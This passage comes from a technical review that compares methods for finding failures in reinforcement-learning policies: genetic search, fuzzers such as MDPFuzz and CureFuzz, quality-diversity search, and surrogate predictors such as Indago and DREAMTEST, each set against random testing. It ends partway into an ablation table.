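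$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It was below 0.25 for 94 percent of the deviations in cart-pole and 99 percent in Mountain Car.

This is a lenient test. The jump in the worked example has a distance of 0.91, so the measure does catch gross mismatches. But it gives most weight to the largest numbers, and the pole's angle in radians is always small. Take a cart at 1.5 m that moves at 0.5 m/s, with the pole rotating at 0.2 rad/s. If the pole leans 5.7 degrees to the right in one state and 5.7 degrees to the left in the other, the distance is only 0.008. In Mountain Car the measure is weaker still, because the standard task limits speed to 0.07. Any two states to the left of −0.2 are then less than 0.25 apart, even if the car is moving in opposite directions. (These figures use the raw state values, and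 the paper mentions no rescaling.)

The assumption that the environment is stochastic is a bigger problem. In their standard forms, neither task has any randomness after the start, and the researchers don't describe adding any. A child made by crossover usually begins in a state from which the policy has already run, and if its observations were unaltered, the policy would repeat that run exactly. If the earlier run passed, the child can fail only because STARLA changed what the policy observed, and if it failed, the child may just repeat a known failure.

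Replacing observations seems to affect STARLA's results a lot. Its two cart-pole totals differ by 494, which is the number of failures among the 1,500 initial runs. The 128 mutated runs can each add at most one more failing state. Without replaced observations, the search would therefore have found failures from at most 622 different states, while 5,441 new random runs would find about 1,789. Random testing looks like the better choice here for finding failing starting conditions. STARLA's extra failures are better evidence of how the policy behaves when its observations are wrong.

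The objection is weaker for a simulator with real randomness, where one starting state can lead to many different episodes. For cart-pole, a simple check would be to rerun every reported failure without replacing anything.

### A policy that fails a third of the time

When a policy fails in a third of random episodes, as this cart-pole policy did, no method can find failures more than three times as often as random testing. The result is weak evidence about policies that rarely fail, which need guided testing most. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real applications.

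STARLA may not work on a much better policy. If the policy failed in 0.23 percent of runs, like the one Lin and colleagues tested, 1,500 random runs would contain about three or four failures, very few for a classifier to learn from. STARLA can add failures from the policy's training, favouring later episodes. But those failures came from earlier versions of the policy, and some happened because training includes deliberately random actions.

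The classifier also needs a fair number of runs before the search can start. Its accuracy on cart-pole dropped when the researchers trained it on fewer than 670 episodes. At 84 minutes each, 670 runs of the satellite model would take 39 days.

### SMARLA: predicting failures during a run

The same group later used the grouping and the random forest in *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), which monitors a policy in operation and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. At every step, the forest receives the groups visited so far and estimates the probability that the episode will end in failure. Zolfagharian presents the two methods as complementary, with STARLA for testing before deployment and SMARLA for the failures that testing misses.

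The new cart-pole policy had trained for 70,000 steps instead of 50,000 and kept the pole up for an average of 193 of 200 steps instead of 124. It still left the track in 215 of 2,200 random episodes, or about 10 percent. The researchers did not repeat the STARLA search on this policy, but they added a highway task in which a car must avoid other cars for 30 steps.

SMARLA can raise its alarm when the estimated probability reaches 50 percent, or when the upper or lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval does. The researchers preferred the upper end because it gives the earliest warning. They tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes per task:

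| Task | Failures | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average steps from alarm to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Mountain Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3 |

In cart-pole, 104 steps is about two seconds of warning. Using the lower end of the interval removed all 11 false alarms but cut the average warning to 83 steps. These episodes involved no splicing or replaced observations, and the forest had to make its prediction before the episode ended, so they provide better evidence than the STARLA experiment does that action values can reveal a coming failure.

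In the highway task, the monitor missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. The researchers report about 96 percent precision, but that figure is an average over safe and unsafe episodes, and 94 percent of the episodes were safe.

The confidence interval is also narrower than it should be. It is calculated as

$$\bar X \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar X$ is the average prediction of the $m$ trees and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Adding trees makes the interval shrink towards zero width even if the forest's predictions get no better, so the interval measures disagreement among the trees and not the chance that an alarm is right.

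The researchers let every episode run to its end after an alarm to check whether the prediction was correct. They did not test whether a backup controller could have used the warning to keep the cart on the track.

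## Fuzzing compared with random testing

STARLA splices recorded episodes and runs only the most promising results, while a fuzzer does less between runs. It slightly alters an earlier starting state, runs the policy from the new one, and uses the outcome to decide what to alter next. Later studies most often compare against the fuzzer MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues released as a preprint in 2021 and published in 2022. Its first experiments did not include random testing, and results conflict among the studies that added it about how much a fuzzer improves on random testing.

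### How MDPFuzz works

MDP stands for Markov decision process, the mathematical model of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. MDPFuzz needs to observe the states and the total reward, but not the inside of the policy. It works as follows:

1. Draw random starting states for two hours and run the policy from each. These starts form the pool.
2. Run the policy again from a slightly shifted copy of each start. The change in total reward, divided by the size of the shift, is the start's sensitivity.
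3. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and add a little random noise.
4. Run the policy from the altered start. If it fails, record the failure.
5. If it passes, add the altered start to the pool when its reward was lower than the original's or when its sequence of states was unfamiliar. Return to step 3.

To judge familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates a probability density for the whole sequence $s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}$:

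$$p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. MDPFuzz computes it from two mixtures of Gaussian distributions, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. If a sequence's density is below 0.01, MDPFuzz treats it as unfamiliar and updates both mixtures so that similar sequences have higher densities in future. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, one update raises a sequence's density from 0.008 to 0.048. Calculating the density of a 100-frame driving run took 0.25 seconds, while comparing the run directly with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds.

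A product of this many fractions tends to be either tiny or enormous. A hundred fractions of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred of 1.1 to about 14,000. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were close to zero or infinity, and that raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. The density therefore sorts runs into two groups but is little help in judging which of two unfamiliar runs is more unusual.

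### The first experiments and the replication

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five policies, three times each. These are the averages:

| Policy | Altered starts | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| CARLA driving, imitation of an expert | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |
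| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi, three cooperating agents | 531,200 | 81 | 0.015% |

The only baseline for these results was MDPFuzz without its density model, and that version found fewer failures on every policy. Random testing might have done about as well on BipedalWalker, because in a later study of what appears to be the same public policy, 1.8 percent of random runs failed, almost the same share as with the full MDPFuzz.

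Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce the comparison with the original code and found serious bugs in it. For Coop Navi, the code stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed during each run, so the pool filled up with final states. The plain fuzzer, the version without a density model, was missing for every task except BipedalWalker, and there it wasted computing time calculating densities it didn't use.

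With the bugs fixed, the density model helped only on CARLA, and the plain fuzzer found more failures on the other three tasks. The researchers could reproduce the original Coop Navi result only by leaving bugs in, which suggests the bugs affected the published figures.

They then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and added random testing and three more tasks: cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi. In Taxi, the policy drives around an 18-by-13 grid to collect a passenger and fails if it hits a wall or attempts an illegal action. Each method had 5,000 runs, including the 1,000 used to fill the fuzzers' pools. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks and about the same number on Lunar Lander.

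The density model still did not help. The plain fuzzer found 175 percent more failures than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu and 33 percent more on CARLA, and the two found about the same number elsewhere. Every method had the same number of runs, so the time spent computing densities cannot explain the difference. Twenty other settings of the mixtures did not change the conclusion. The fuzzers' advantage over random testing must therefore come from the simpler parts, sensitivity and the preference for low reward.

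The tie on Lunar Lander is harder to explain. The policy failed from only about 0.5 percent of starting conditions, but many of these were clustered in one corner of the range, where a fuzzer should have been able to find one failure after another. Mazouni and Gotlieb interpreted the tie as a limitation of searching by small changes.

### Searching for variety

CureFuzz replaces the density model with a measure of novelty that takes less computation. It uses two small neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to copy the first network's output on every state the fuzzer reaches. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar states, so its average error over a run measures how new the run is. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that CureFuzz found an average of 658 BipedalWalker falls in 12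 hours, compared with 126 for MDPFuzz.

Speed may account for much of that difference. CureFuzz took 0.011 seconds to measure novelty on this task, while MDPFuzz took 0.97 seconds. He, Yang and colleagues did not include random testing, which spends no time measuring novelty.

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for different failures rather than as many as possible. They use quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary search that keeps the best example of each kind of behaviour. In Lunar Lander, for example, they describe each run by the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground, and they divide the possible pairs into a 50-by-50 grid.

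MAP-Elites, one of the two algorithms tested, keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell of the grid. It creates new runs by altering the starts of the ones it has kept. A new run can fill an empty cell or replace a run with a higher reward, so nearly identical crashes can fill only one cell. The other algorithm, Novelty Search, ignores reward and searches only for behaviour unlike that of earlier runs.

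With 5,000 runs per method and ten repetitions, the number of failures compared with random testing was:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

In Lunar Lander, the failures found by MAP-Elites also filled 189 percent more cells than those found by random testing. In the other two tasks, all methods found about the same variety of failing behaviour.

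How varied the failures appear depends on what the tester measures. The final states of the Lunar Lander failures were up to 30 percent closer together than under random testing, although the first landings varied more. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander touched down in many places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. The choice of measurements also affects how many failures the search finds. On BipedalWalker, Novelty Search found 90 percent more failures than random testing with one pair of measurements and about 20 percent fewer with another, while MAP-Elites always found more than random testing.

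SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping runs that look repetitive. During a run, a neural network compares the states so far with stored sequences, and the run continues or stops according to a vote among these comparisons. This could save a lot of time on a slow simulator if the network detects repetition early. However, it also stops some runs that would have failed later with no sign of it in their early states.

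### Five fuzzers under equal conditions

In July 2026, Kang, You and colleagues compared all these methods with random testing in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They also tested G-Model, which trains a generative model on ordinary test cases and then steers it towards unusual outcomes. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz that takes account of the replication. They describe its guidance as lightweight but do not say whether it still includes the density model.

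The chosen policies rarely fail. In 1,000 random runs, the failure rates were 1.1 percent for Mountain Car, 1.6 percent for BipedalWalker and 7.2 percent for CARLA. The test cases differ greatly in size. Only the starting position varies in Mountain Car, 15 values describe the ground in BipedalWalker, and the fuzzers can alter 63 values in CARLA, including the positions of other vehicles.

A failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy passed from the same start, a rule meant to exclude impossible starts. The second policies had failure rates of 0 percent on the first two tasks and 2.5 percent on CARLA.

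Every method had 12 hours per task on the same hardware, the same initial starts, and the settings its inventors recommend. The averages over five repetitions were as follows, with the share of runs that failed in brackets:

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.2%) |
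| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on every task. On BipedalWalker it found 11,945 failures, 48.82 percent more than random testing did. Its lead on Mountain Car was only 2 percent, about as large as the usual variation between repetitions. On CARLA it found 85 percent more, but the standard deviation of its count was 55 percent of the average, so five repetitions are too few to establish the size of the lead.

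Random testing came second on both simpler tasks, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it. It completed 444,764 BipedalWalker runs in 12 hours, or about 0.1 seconds per run. SeqDivFuzz completed 7,413 runs and stopped within eight hours because it had discarded all its starts, so it took up to 3.9 seconds per run. Checking whether a run was repetitive evidently took far longer than finishing it.

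CureFuzz also discards starts and stopped early on both tasks. On BipedalWalker it recorded exactly 1,000 failures in each of the five repetitions, the same as the number of starts it was given, so a limit in the program probably set the total. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well CureFuzz's measure of novelty guides a search. MDPFuzz found almost 12 times as many failures as CureFuzz in this comparison, whereas He, Yang and colleagues reported that CureFuzz found more.

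The best method also depends on when testing stops. Kang and colleagues measured the area under each curve of failures over time, which gives more weight to failures found early. On BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search had an area of 54,275 and random testing 48,439, although random testing had found more failures by the end. Quality-diversity search must have been ahead for much of the 12 hours before random testing overtook it. MDPFuzz had the largest area on all three tasks.

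Kang and colleagues also report how many alterations it took to produce each failure. In Mountain Car, the average was about one for MDPFuzz, quality-diversity search and SeqDivFuzz, and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. This is probably the number of alterations between the original start and the failing one. It can't be the number of runs per failure, since MDPFuzz needed 76.

### Many failures of the same kind

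A fuzzer can find many failures by repeatedly testing similar starts. Suppose a policy has two separate failure regions, each covering 0.5 percent of starts. On average, 1,000 random runs would find about five failures in each. A fuzzer at the edge of one region, where a quarter of small alterations lead to a failure, could find 250 failures in 1,000 runs without reaching the other region. MDPFuzz is prone to this because it picks starts with high sensitivity more often, and starts near the edge of a failure region have high sensitivity.

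Kang and colleagues' count of "unique" failures can include near-duplicates, because they treat two failures as different if either the start or the path differs, even slightly. He, Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they divided the state space into a grid and counted the cells that contained failures. With 100 divisions per value, G-Model's 185.4 failures in Coop Navi occupied an average of 184.6 cells, so the grid grouped almost none of them together.

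To measure variety separately, Kang and colleagues grouped the failures into clusters, once by starting condition and once by the policy's behaviour. In Mountain Car, every method's failures formed two clusters of behaviour. On the other tasks, the average numbers of clusters were:

| Method | BipedalWalker starts | BipedalWalker behaviour | CARLA starts | CARLA behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
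| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds of behaviour. Random testing found about half as many failures but three times as many kinds. There was no such trade-off on BipedalWalker, where MDPFuzz's failures formed 13 clusters, compared with 2 for the much smaller sets of failures from CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz. Many of the cluster counts are exactly 2.0, which is probably the minimum possible, because the usual score for choosing the number of clusters needs at least two.

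Tests that fail from varied starting states can still fail in similar ways. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied failing starts on BipedalWalker, but they led to only two kinds of fall. According to the study's text, SeqDivFuzz also had the most varied behaviour there, but the study's table contradicts this. The same caution applies to Lin and colleagues' finding that Prior Random Testing spreads its test cases more evenly than random testing does.

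Kang and colleagues checked whether some of the BipedalWalker clusters had a physical meaning. In one, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards. In another, it leaned too far back, failed to recover and fell backwards. A developer would want to see both kinds of failure. Different fuzzers also reached their failures from almost entirely different starts, so they recommend combining a fast fuzzer with one that seeks variety.

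### Retraining and monitoring

Kang and colleagues then used the BipedalWalker failures to retrain the policy, separately for each method. The training data consisted of 10,000 steps from failed runs and 90,000 from normal ones, with the steps from failures ten times as likely to be drawn. After retraining, they ran the fuzzers again for 12 hours and compared the number of failures with the number before:

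| Source of failures for retraining | Change found by the same method | Change found by random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% |
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% |

The study highlights that quality-diversity search found 42 percent fewer failures in that policy than before, but random testing found 15 percent more and MDPFuzz found 31 percent more. The policy had improved on the kinds of starting states that quality-diversity search produces and become worse on others. Random testing is the more relevant check here because it reflects how often the policy fails across the whole range of starting states.

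Retraining the policy on SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the number of failures that each of the six methods found by 2 to 80 percent, even though SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest. The variety of failures may therefore matter more than their number for repairing a policy. This result comes from only one policy on one task, though, and retraining on MDPFuzz's less varied starting states also reduced the number of failures that random testing found.

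After retraining, the policy also failed in cases it had passed before. The original policy failed in 16 cases from a fixed set of 1,000 random ones. After retraining on MDPFuzz's failures, it failed in 13, of which 9 were new. After retraining on the failures found by quality-diversity search, it failed in 19, of which 15 were new. Some of these changes may be due to chance if the simulator's random events were not fixed. A developer who reran only the old failures would see a large improvement and miss the new failures.

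For the monitoring test, Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on short stretches of observations and actions to recognise runs that end in a fall. It was right in 93 to 100 percent of cases, even for failures from a fuzzer it had not been trained on. Since 30 percent of the examples were failures, always predicting success would score 70 percent. But the failing examples were the last 25 steps before a fall, when the robot may already have been losing its balance. SMARLA's cart-pole alarms came 104 steps before failure on average, which is a harder test of prediction.

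### Why the results differ

Arranged by failure rate, the comparisons of MDPFuzz with random testing look like this:

| Task and study | Values varied | Failure rate | MDPFuzz compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues | 2 | 0.06% | 96 runs to the first failure instead of 2,177, after 2,000 preparatory runs |
| Lunar Lander, Lin and colleagues | 2 | 0.16% | 616 runs instead of 533 |
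| Cart-pole, Lin and colleagues | 4 | 0.23% | 2,341 runs instead of 492 |
| Lunar Lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb | 2 | 0.5% | Equal numbers of failures in 5,000 runs |
| Mountain Car, Kang and colleagues | 1 | 1.1% | 2% more failures in 12 hours |
| BipedalWalker, Kang and colleagues | 15 | 1.6% | 49% more |
| CARLA, Kang and colleagues | 63 | 7.2% | 85% more |

Kang and colleagues attribute fuzzing's growing advantage over random testing across their three tasks to complexity, since random testing covers a large space poorly. But the number of values, the failure rate and the time per run all rise together in their study, so it cannot separate their effects. Mazouni and Gotlieb's fuzzers also beat random testing on cart-pole and Taxi, which have only four values each.

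The failure rate probably matters because a fuzzer needs a failure, or a near failure, to work from. In cart-pole, all passing runs earn the same reward, so a start has nonzero sensitivity only if it or its shifted copy fails. Lin and colleagues filled the pool with starts that passed and measured the time to the first failure, so MDPFuzz had almost nothing to guide it. Mazouni and Gotlieb kept failing starts in the pool and counted all the failures found in 5,000 runs. Their fuzzers could return to the edges of known failure regions, which doesn't help find the first failure but is very effective for finding more.

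The same difference may explain the conflicting results for quality-diversity search on Lunar Lander. Lin and colleagues found it slightly slower than random testing to reach a first failure, while Mazouni and colleagues found up to three times as many failures with it. Their version of MAP-Elites begins with 1,000 random runs, which would produce about five failures before the guided search starts if the failure rate were 0.5 percent.

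The time each run takes also affects how the methods rank. In Kang and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment, MDPFuzz found 44 percent more failures per run than random testing but completed 29 percent fewer runs, so it found only 2 percent more failures in total. On a slower simulator, choosing test cases would take up a smaller share of the time, and MDPFuzz's lead would be closer to 44 percent. On BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search had the highest share of failing runs, but it took about 0.33 seconds per run, compared with 0.12 for MDPFuzz. If the shares and the overhead stayed the same, it would find failures faster than MDPFuzz once a simulation took longer than about 0.3 seconds.

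When runs are fast, random testing can find even rare failures. The simulated Go2 robot's policy failed in 0.036 percent of runs. A policy with that failure rate would fail about 160 times in 444,764 runs, which is how many random testing completed in 12 hours on BipedalWalker.

When runs are very slow, a fuzzer may never finish preparing its initial pool. Filling a pool with 1,000 starts and measuring their sensitivities takes 2,000 runs, which would take 117 days on the satellite model at 84 minutes per run. Surrogate-based methods such as DREAMTEST, which Xu and colleagues compared with MDPFuzz, are meant for far smaller budgets.

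## Learned predictors that reduce the number of real runs

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the record of a policy's training to predict where the finished policy will fail, and uses real runs only for the test cases where failure seems most likely. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has already completed thousands of episodes by the time testing starts, and failed in many of them, so the tester has data from the start. A fuzzer needs many runs before its search has anything to work from.

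### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes produces almost no failures to learn from. Earlier versions of the same policy failed far more often. Uesato and colleagues assumed that test cases which were difficult for the weaker versions are still the more difficult ones for the final policy. The predicted probabilities will then be much too high, but their order may be right, and a search needs only the order. The method works like this:

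1. Collect the test case and the outcome of each training episode.
2. Train a neural network on these records to output a failure probability $f(x)$ for a test case $x$.
3. Draw many random test cases and compute $f$ for each, which requires no simulation.
4. Run the final policy on the test case with the highest $f$. If it passes, return to step 3.

With a learned predictor, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure in a driving policy was 5, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Each test case was a track shape. For a humanoid robot that had to stay on its feet from a given starting pose, the median was 33 instead of 110,000. These are about 200 and 3,300 times fewer episodes, a far larger reduction than any fuzzer has achieved over random testing. DeepMind (2019) said the method found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find.

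The same network can guide importance sampling when the aim is to estimate a failure rate. If $f$ were exactly right, drawing test cases in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the original distribution, would minimize the variance of the estimate.

### Indago: a classifier with a search

Choosing test cases from a random pool limits the search to what the pool contains. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) also trained a predictor on the training log, but they replaced the pool with a step-by-step search. Their tool, Indago, repeatedly changes a test case to raise its predicted failure probability and runs the policy only on the final test case.

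The surrogate is a small neural network that takes only the test case as input. Failures are rare in the log, so each one gets a larger weight in training. An episode's weight is the total number of episodes divided by twice the number in its class (pass or fail). If 200 of 8,000 episodes failed, each failure has a weight of 20 and each pass about 0.5. Biagiola and Tonella also dropped the start of the log, when the policy was acting almost at random and failed regardless of the test case.

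Indago can search by hill climbing or with a genetic algorithm. Hill climbing takes one test case, tries several small changes and keeps the version with the highest predicted probability of failure. The genetic algorithm resembles STARLA's but combines test cases instead of recorded episodes. Both methods can start from failures in the log, and both can use the network's gradient to find which input value affects the prediction most and in which direction to move it.

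The three tasks have since become standard for this kind of study. In Parking, a car must reach a given space without hitting parked cars, and 24 values describe the layout and the car's starting position. The MuJoCo Humanoid must stay up for 300 steps, starting from a pose defined by 47 values that each vary by up to 0.03. In the DonkeyCar simulator, 24 values describe the track.

The classifiers were not very accurate. On held-out episodes from the log, only about a quarter of the failures predicted for Parking and DonkeyCar were real, and the classifiers missed more than 80 percent of the actual ones. The Humanoid classifier was better, with 62 percent precision and 48 percent recall. Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search needs only a rough direction. Each search method proposed 100 test cases, and they repeated everything ten times. On the Humanoid and DonkeyCar, where results vary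 between runs, they ran each test case ten times and counted a failure if more than half of the runs failed. These are the average numbers of failures, with both Indago searches starting from logged failures and using the gradient:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random pool, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
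| Indago, genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Rerunning the failures in the log | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Uesato and colleagues' method and random testing both found about one failure in 100 runs here, so the method did not reproduce the very large saving reported on a humanoid. The policy, log and network all differed from those in the humanoid study, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it shows how much the gain depends on the log.

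Biagiola and Tonella report that Indago finds 50 percent more failures than the random pool. That figure is for hill climbing, averaged over the tasks, and none of the gain comes from Parking. The genetic search found about four times as many failures as the pool, but they recommend hill climbing because its failures are more varied. They grouped the failing test cases into $k$ clusters and measured how evenly a method's failures spread over them:

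$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\log_2\eta_i}{\log_2 k}.$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the share of failures in cluster $i$. The measure is 0 if all failures fall in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly across clusters. In Parking, hill climbing scored 0.93 and the genetic search scored 0.02, so nearly all of the genetic search's 27 failures started from similar layouts.

Each policy was trained further on the test cases it had failed, to check that the failures were avoidable. It learned to pass them, which proves that some policy can. This check takes more computing than running a second policy, but it also works when no second policy exists.

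### Searching for different failures

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents *Indago-Nexus*, which scores each candidate test case on its predicted failure probability and, for variety, on its distance from the test cases already selected. The search keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores, then selects either the one most likely to fail or the one at the "knee", where a small gain in one score would mean a large loss in the other. Selecting the knee candidate worked best in most settings.

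A failure counted as unique if the policy's path fell in a new cluster. Indago-Nexus found up to 83 percent more unique failures than Indago on DonkeyCar and up to 40 percent more in Parking, and took up to 67 percent less time to find failures. These are the best results among eight versions of the method. The comparison used Indago's genetic search, which Biagiola and Tonella had already found to produce less varied failures than hill climbing, so the results don't show how Indago-Nexus compares with hill climbing on variety.

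### DREAMTEST: predicting the whole episode

All these surrogates go straight from the test case to a prediction and ignore what happened during the episode. Xu and colleagues use the rest of the log as well. Their surrogate, DREAMTEST, is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation changes after each action. It generates an entire episode, which they call an imagined episode, without running the simulator or the policy:

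1. A network converts the test case into an initial state. Part of this state is random, so one test case can lead to several different episodes.
2. The model predicts the action that the policy would take. It learned this by copying the actions in the log.
3. It computes the next state from the previous state, the action and the test case. The test case enters again at every step, so the shape of a bend is still available when the imagined car gets there.
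4. It predicts the probability $d_t$ that the episode ends at this step, and the probability $y_t$ that such an ending is a failure.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or the time limit is reached.

During training, the model receives the recorded observation at every step, but in an imagined episode it receives only its own predictions. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained it to predict several steps ahead without the observations in between.

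The failure score of one imagined episode weights each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends there:

$$s = \sum_t S_{t-1}\,d_t\,y_t, \qquad S_t = \prod_{j\le t}(1-d_j).$$

$S_t$ is the probability that the episode is still going after step $t$, and any probability left at the last step is added to that step's weight. Suppose an imagined parking manoeuvre has three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 for the first two and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The weights are 0.1, then $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, and the remaining 0.45 for the last step. The score is

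$$0.1\times0.2+0.45\times0.9+0.45\times0.4=0.605.$$

A plain average of the three predictions would be 0.5, and the highest is 0.9. The weighting gives little influence to predictions at moments when the episode is unlikely to end. For each test case, DREAMTEST averages the scores of several imagined episodes.

Xu and colleagues compared it with five surrogates that see only the test case, including Indago's classifier. They sorted unseen test cases by score and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. This is 1 if every failure ranks above every pass, and about equal to the failure rate if the order is random. With outcomes from rerunning the final policy, the averages were:

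| Task | Failure rate | Best other surrogate | DREAMTEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

The lead on the Humanoid is not statistically significant. DREAMTEST also did well on test cases outside the range of its training data. In Parking, with starting positions further out than any in the log, it scored 0.203 and the best other surrogate scored 0.083. But for parking spaces absent from the log, the scores were 0.067 and 0.058, a difference that could be due to chance.

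### New failures in 50 real runs

The main experiment gave each method 50 validation runs, repeated ten times. Xu and colleagues combined the surrogates with three searches: Indago's genetic search, its hill climbing, and ranking, which takes the highest scores from a pool of 3,000 random test cases. Hill climbing follows the gradient of the score, so they could use it only with DREAMTEST and Indago's classifier. They averaged ten separately trained copies of each surrogate. These are the average numbers of new failures for the best combinations:

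| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMTEST | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 21.5 (ranking) | 12.2 (ranking) |
| Best rival surrogate | 11.2 (genetic) | 17.6 (hill climbing) | 6.8 (ranking) |
| DREAMTEST's lead | 29% | 22% | 79% |
| p-value | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |

The leads are significant in Parking and on DonkeyCar, but not on the Humanoid. A tester would not know in advance which search suits a new policy, so the results for a single search are more useful. With ranking, DREAMTEST found more new failures than every other surrogate on all three tasks. But in Parking, ranking found only 6.6 new failures, less than half as many as hill climbing. Indago-Nexus, which Xu and colleagues could run only in Parking, found 5.7.

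Much of DREAMTEST's result on Humanoid comes from averaging ten copies. A single copy found 12.7 failures, only one more than the 11.7 found by the best single rival in the results table, though the paper's text gives the best single rival's figure as 10.8.

On DonkeyCar, the final policy failed on 12.8 percent of the logged tracks, so 50 random tracks should contain about six failures, but random testing found 0.7 or fewer. The same calculation gives 0.7 failures for Parking and 3.3 for the Humanoid, which roughly agrees with the results. The logged DonkeyCar tracks may have been harder than the ones the track generator produced for the test, but Xu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The size of DREAMTEST's gain therefore depends on the baseline. The policy failed on about 24 percent of the tracks that DREAMTEST selected, which is at least 17 times the random result but only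 about twice the rate in the log.

Training one copy of the surrogate took about 20 minutes for Parking or the Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, while Indago's classifier took less than 10 minutes. Training ten copies one after another would take over three hours, or ten hours for DonkeyCar, though a tester can reuse them for later searches. Scoring 3,000 test cases then takes about 30 seconds. A full genetic search, with its 50 real runs, took between 25 minutes and two hours.

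On a fast simulator, random testing would find more failures than DREAMTEST in the time needed for training. The quicker of Parking and the Humanoid takes at most 2.4 seconds per run, so a tester could do 5,000 random runs of it in the 200 minutes needed to train ten copies. At the rates above, those runs would contain about 70 failures if the quicker one is Parking, or 330 if it is the Humanoid. DREAMTEST found 14.5 and 21.5, respectively.

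If each run took 84 minutes, like the satellite model's, 200 minutes would be enough for only two runs, so the training time would hardly matter. But collecting a log as large as Parking's 5,099 episodes would take ten months at that speed. These surrogates are therefore most useful where training episodes run quickly but test runs are slow, for example when a policy is trained in a simple simulator and tested in a detailed one or on hardware. None of the four studies of such surrogates tested that situation, as each used the same simulator for training and testing.

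### Which parts of DREAMTEST matter

To find out whether imagined episodes help, Xu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and measured the ranking score again. This time they used the outcomes in the training log, so the numbers differ slightly from those above:

| Version | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
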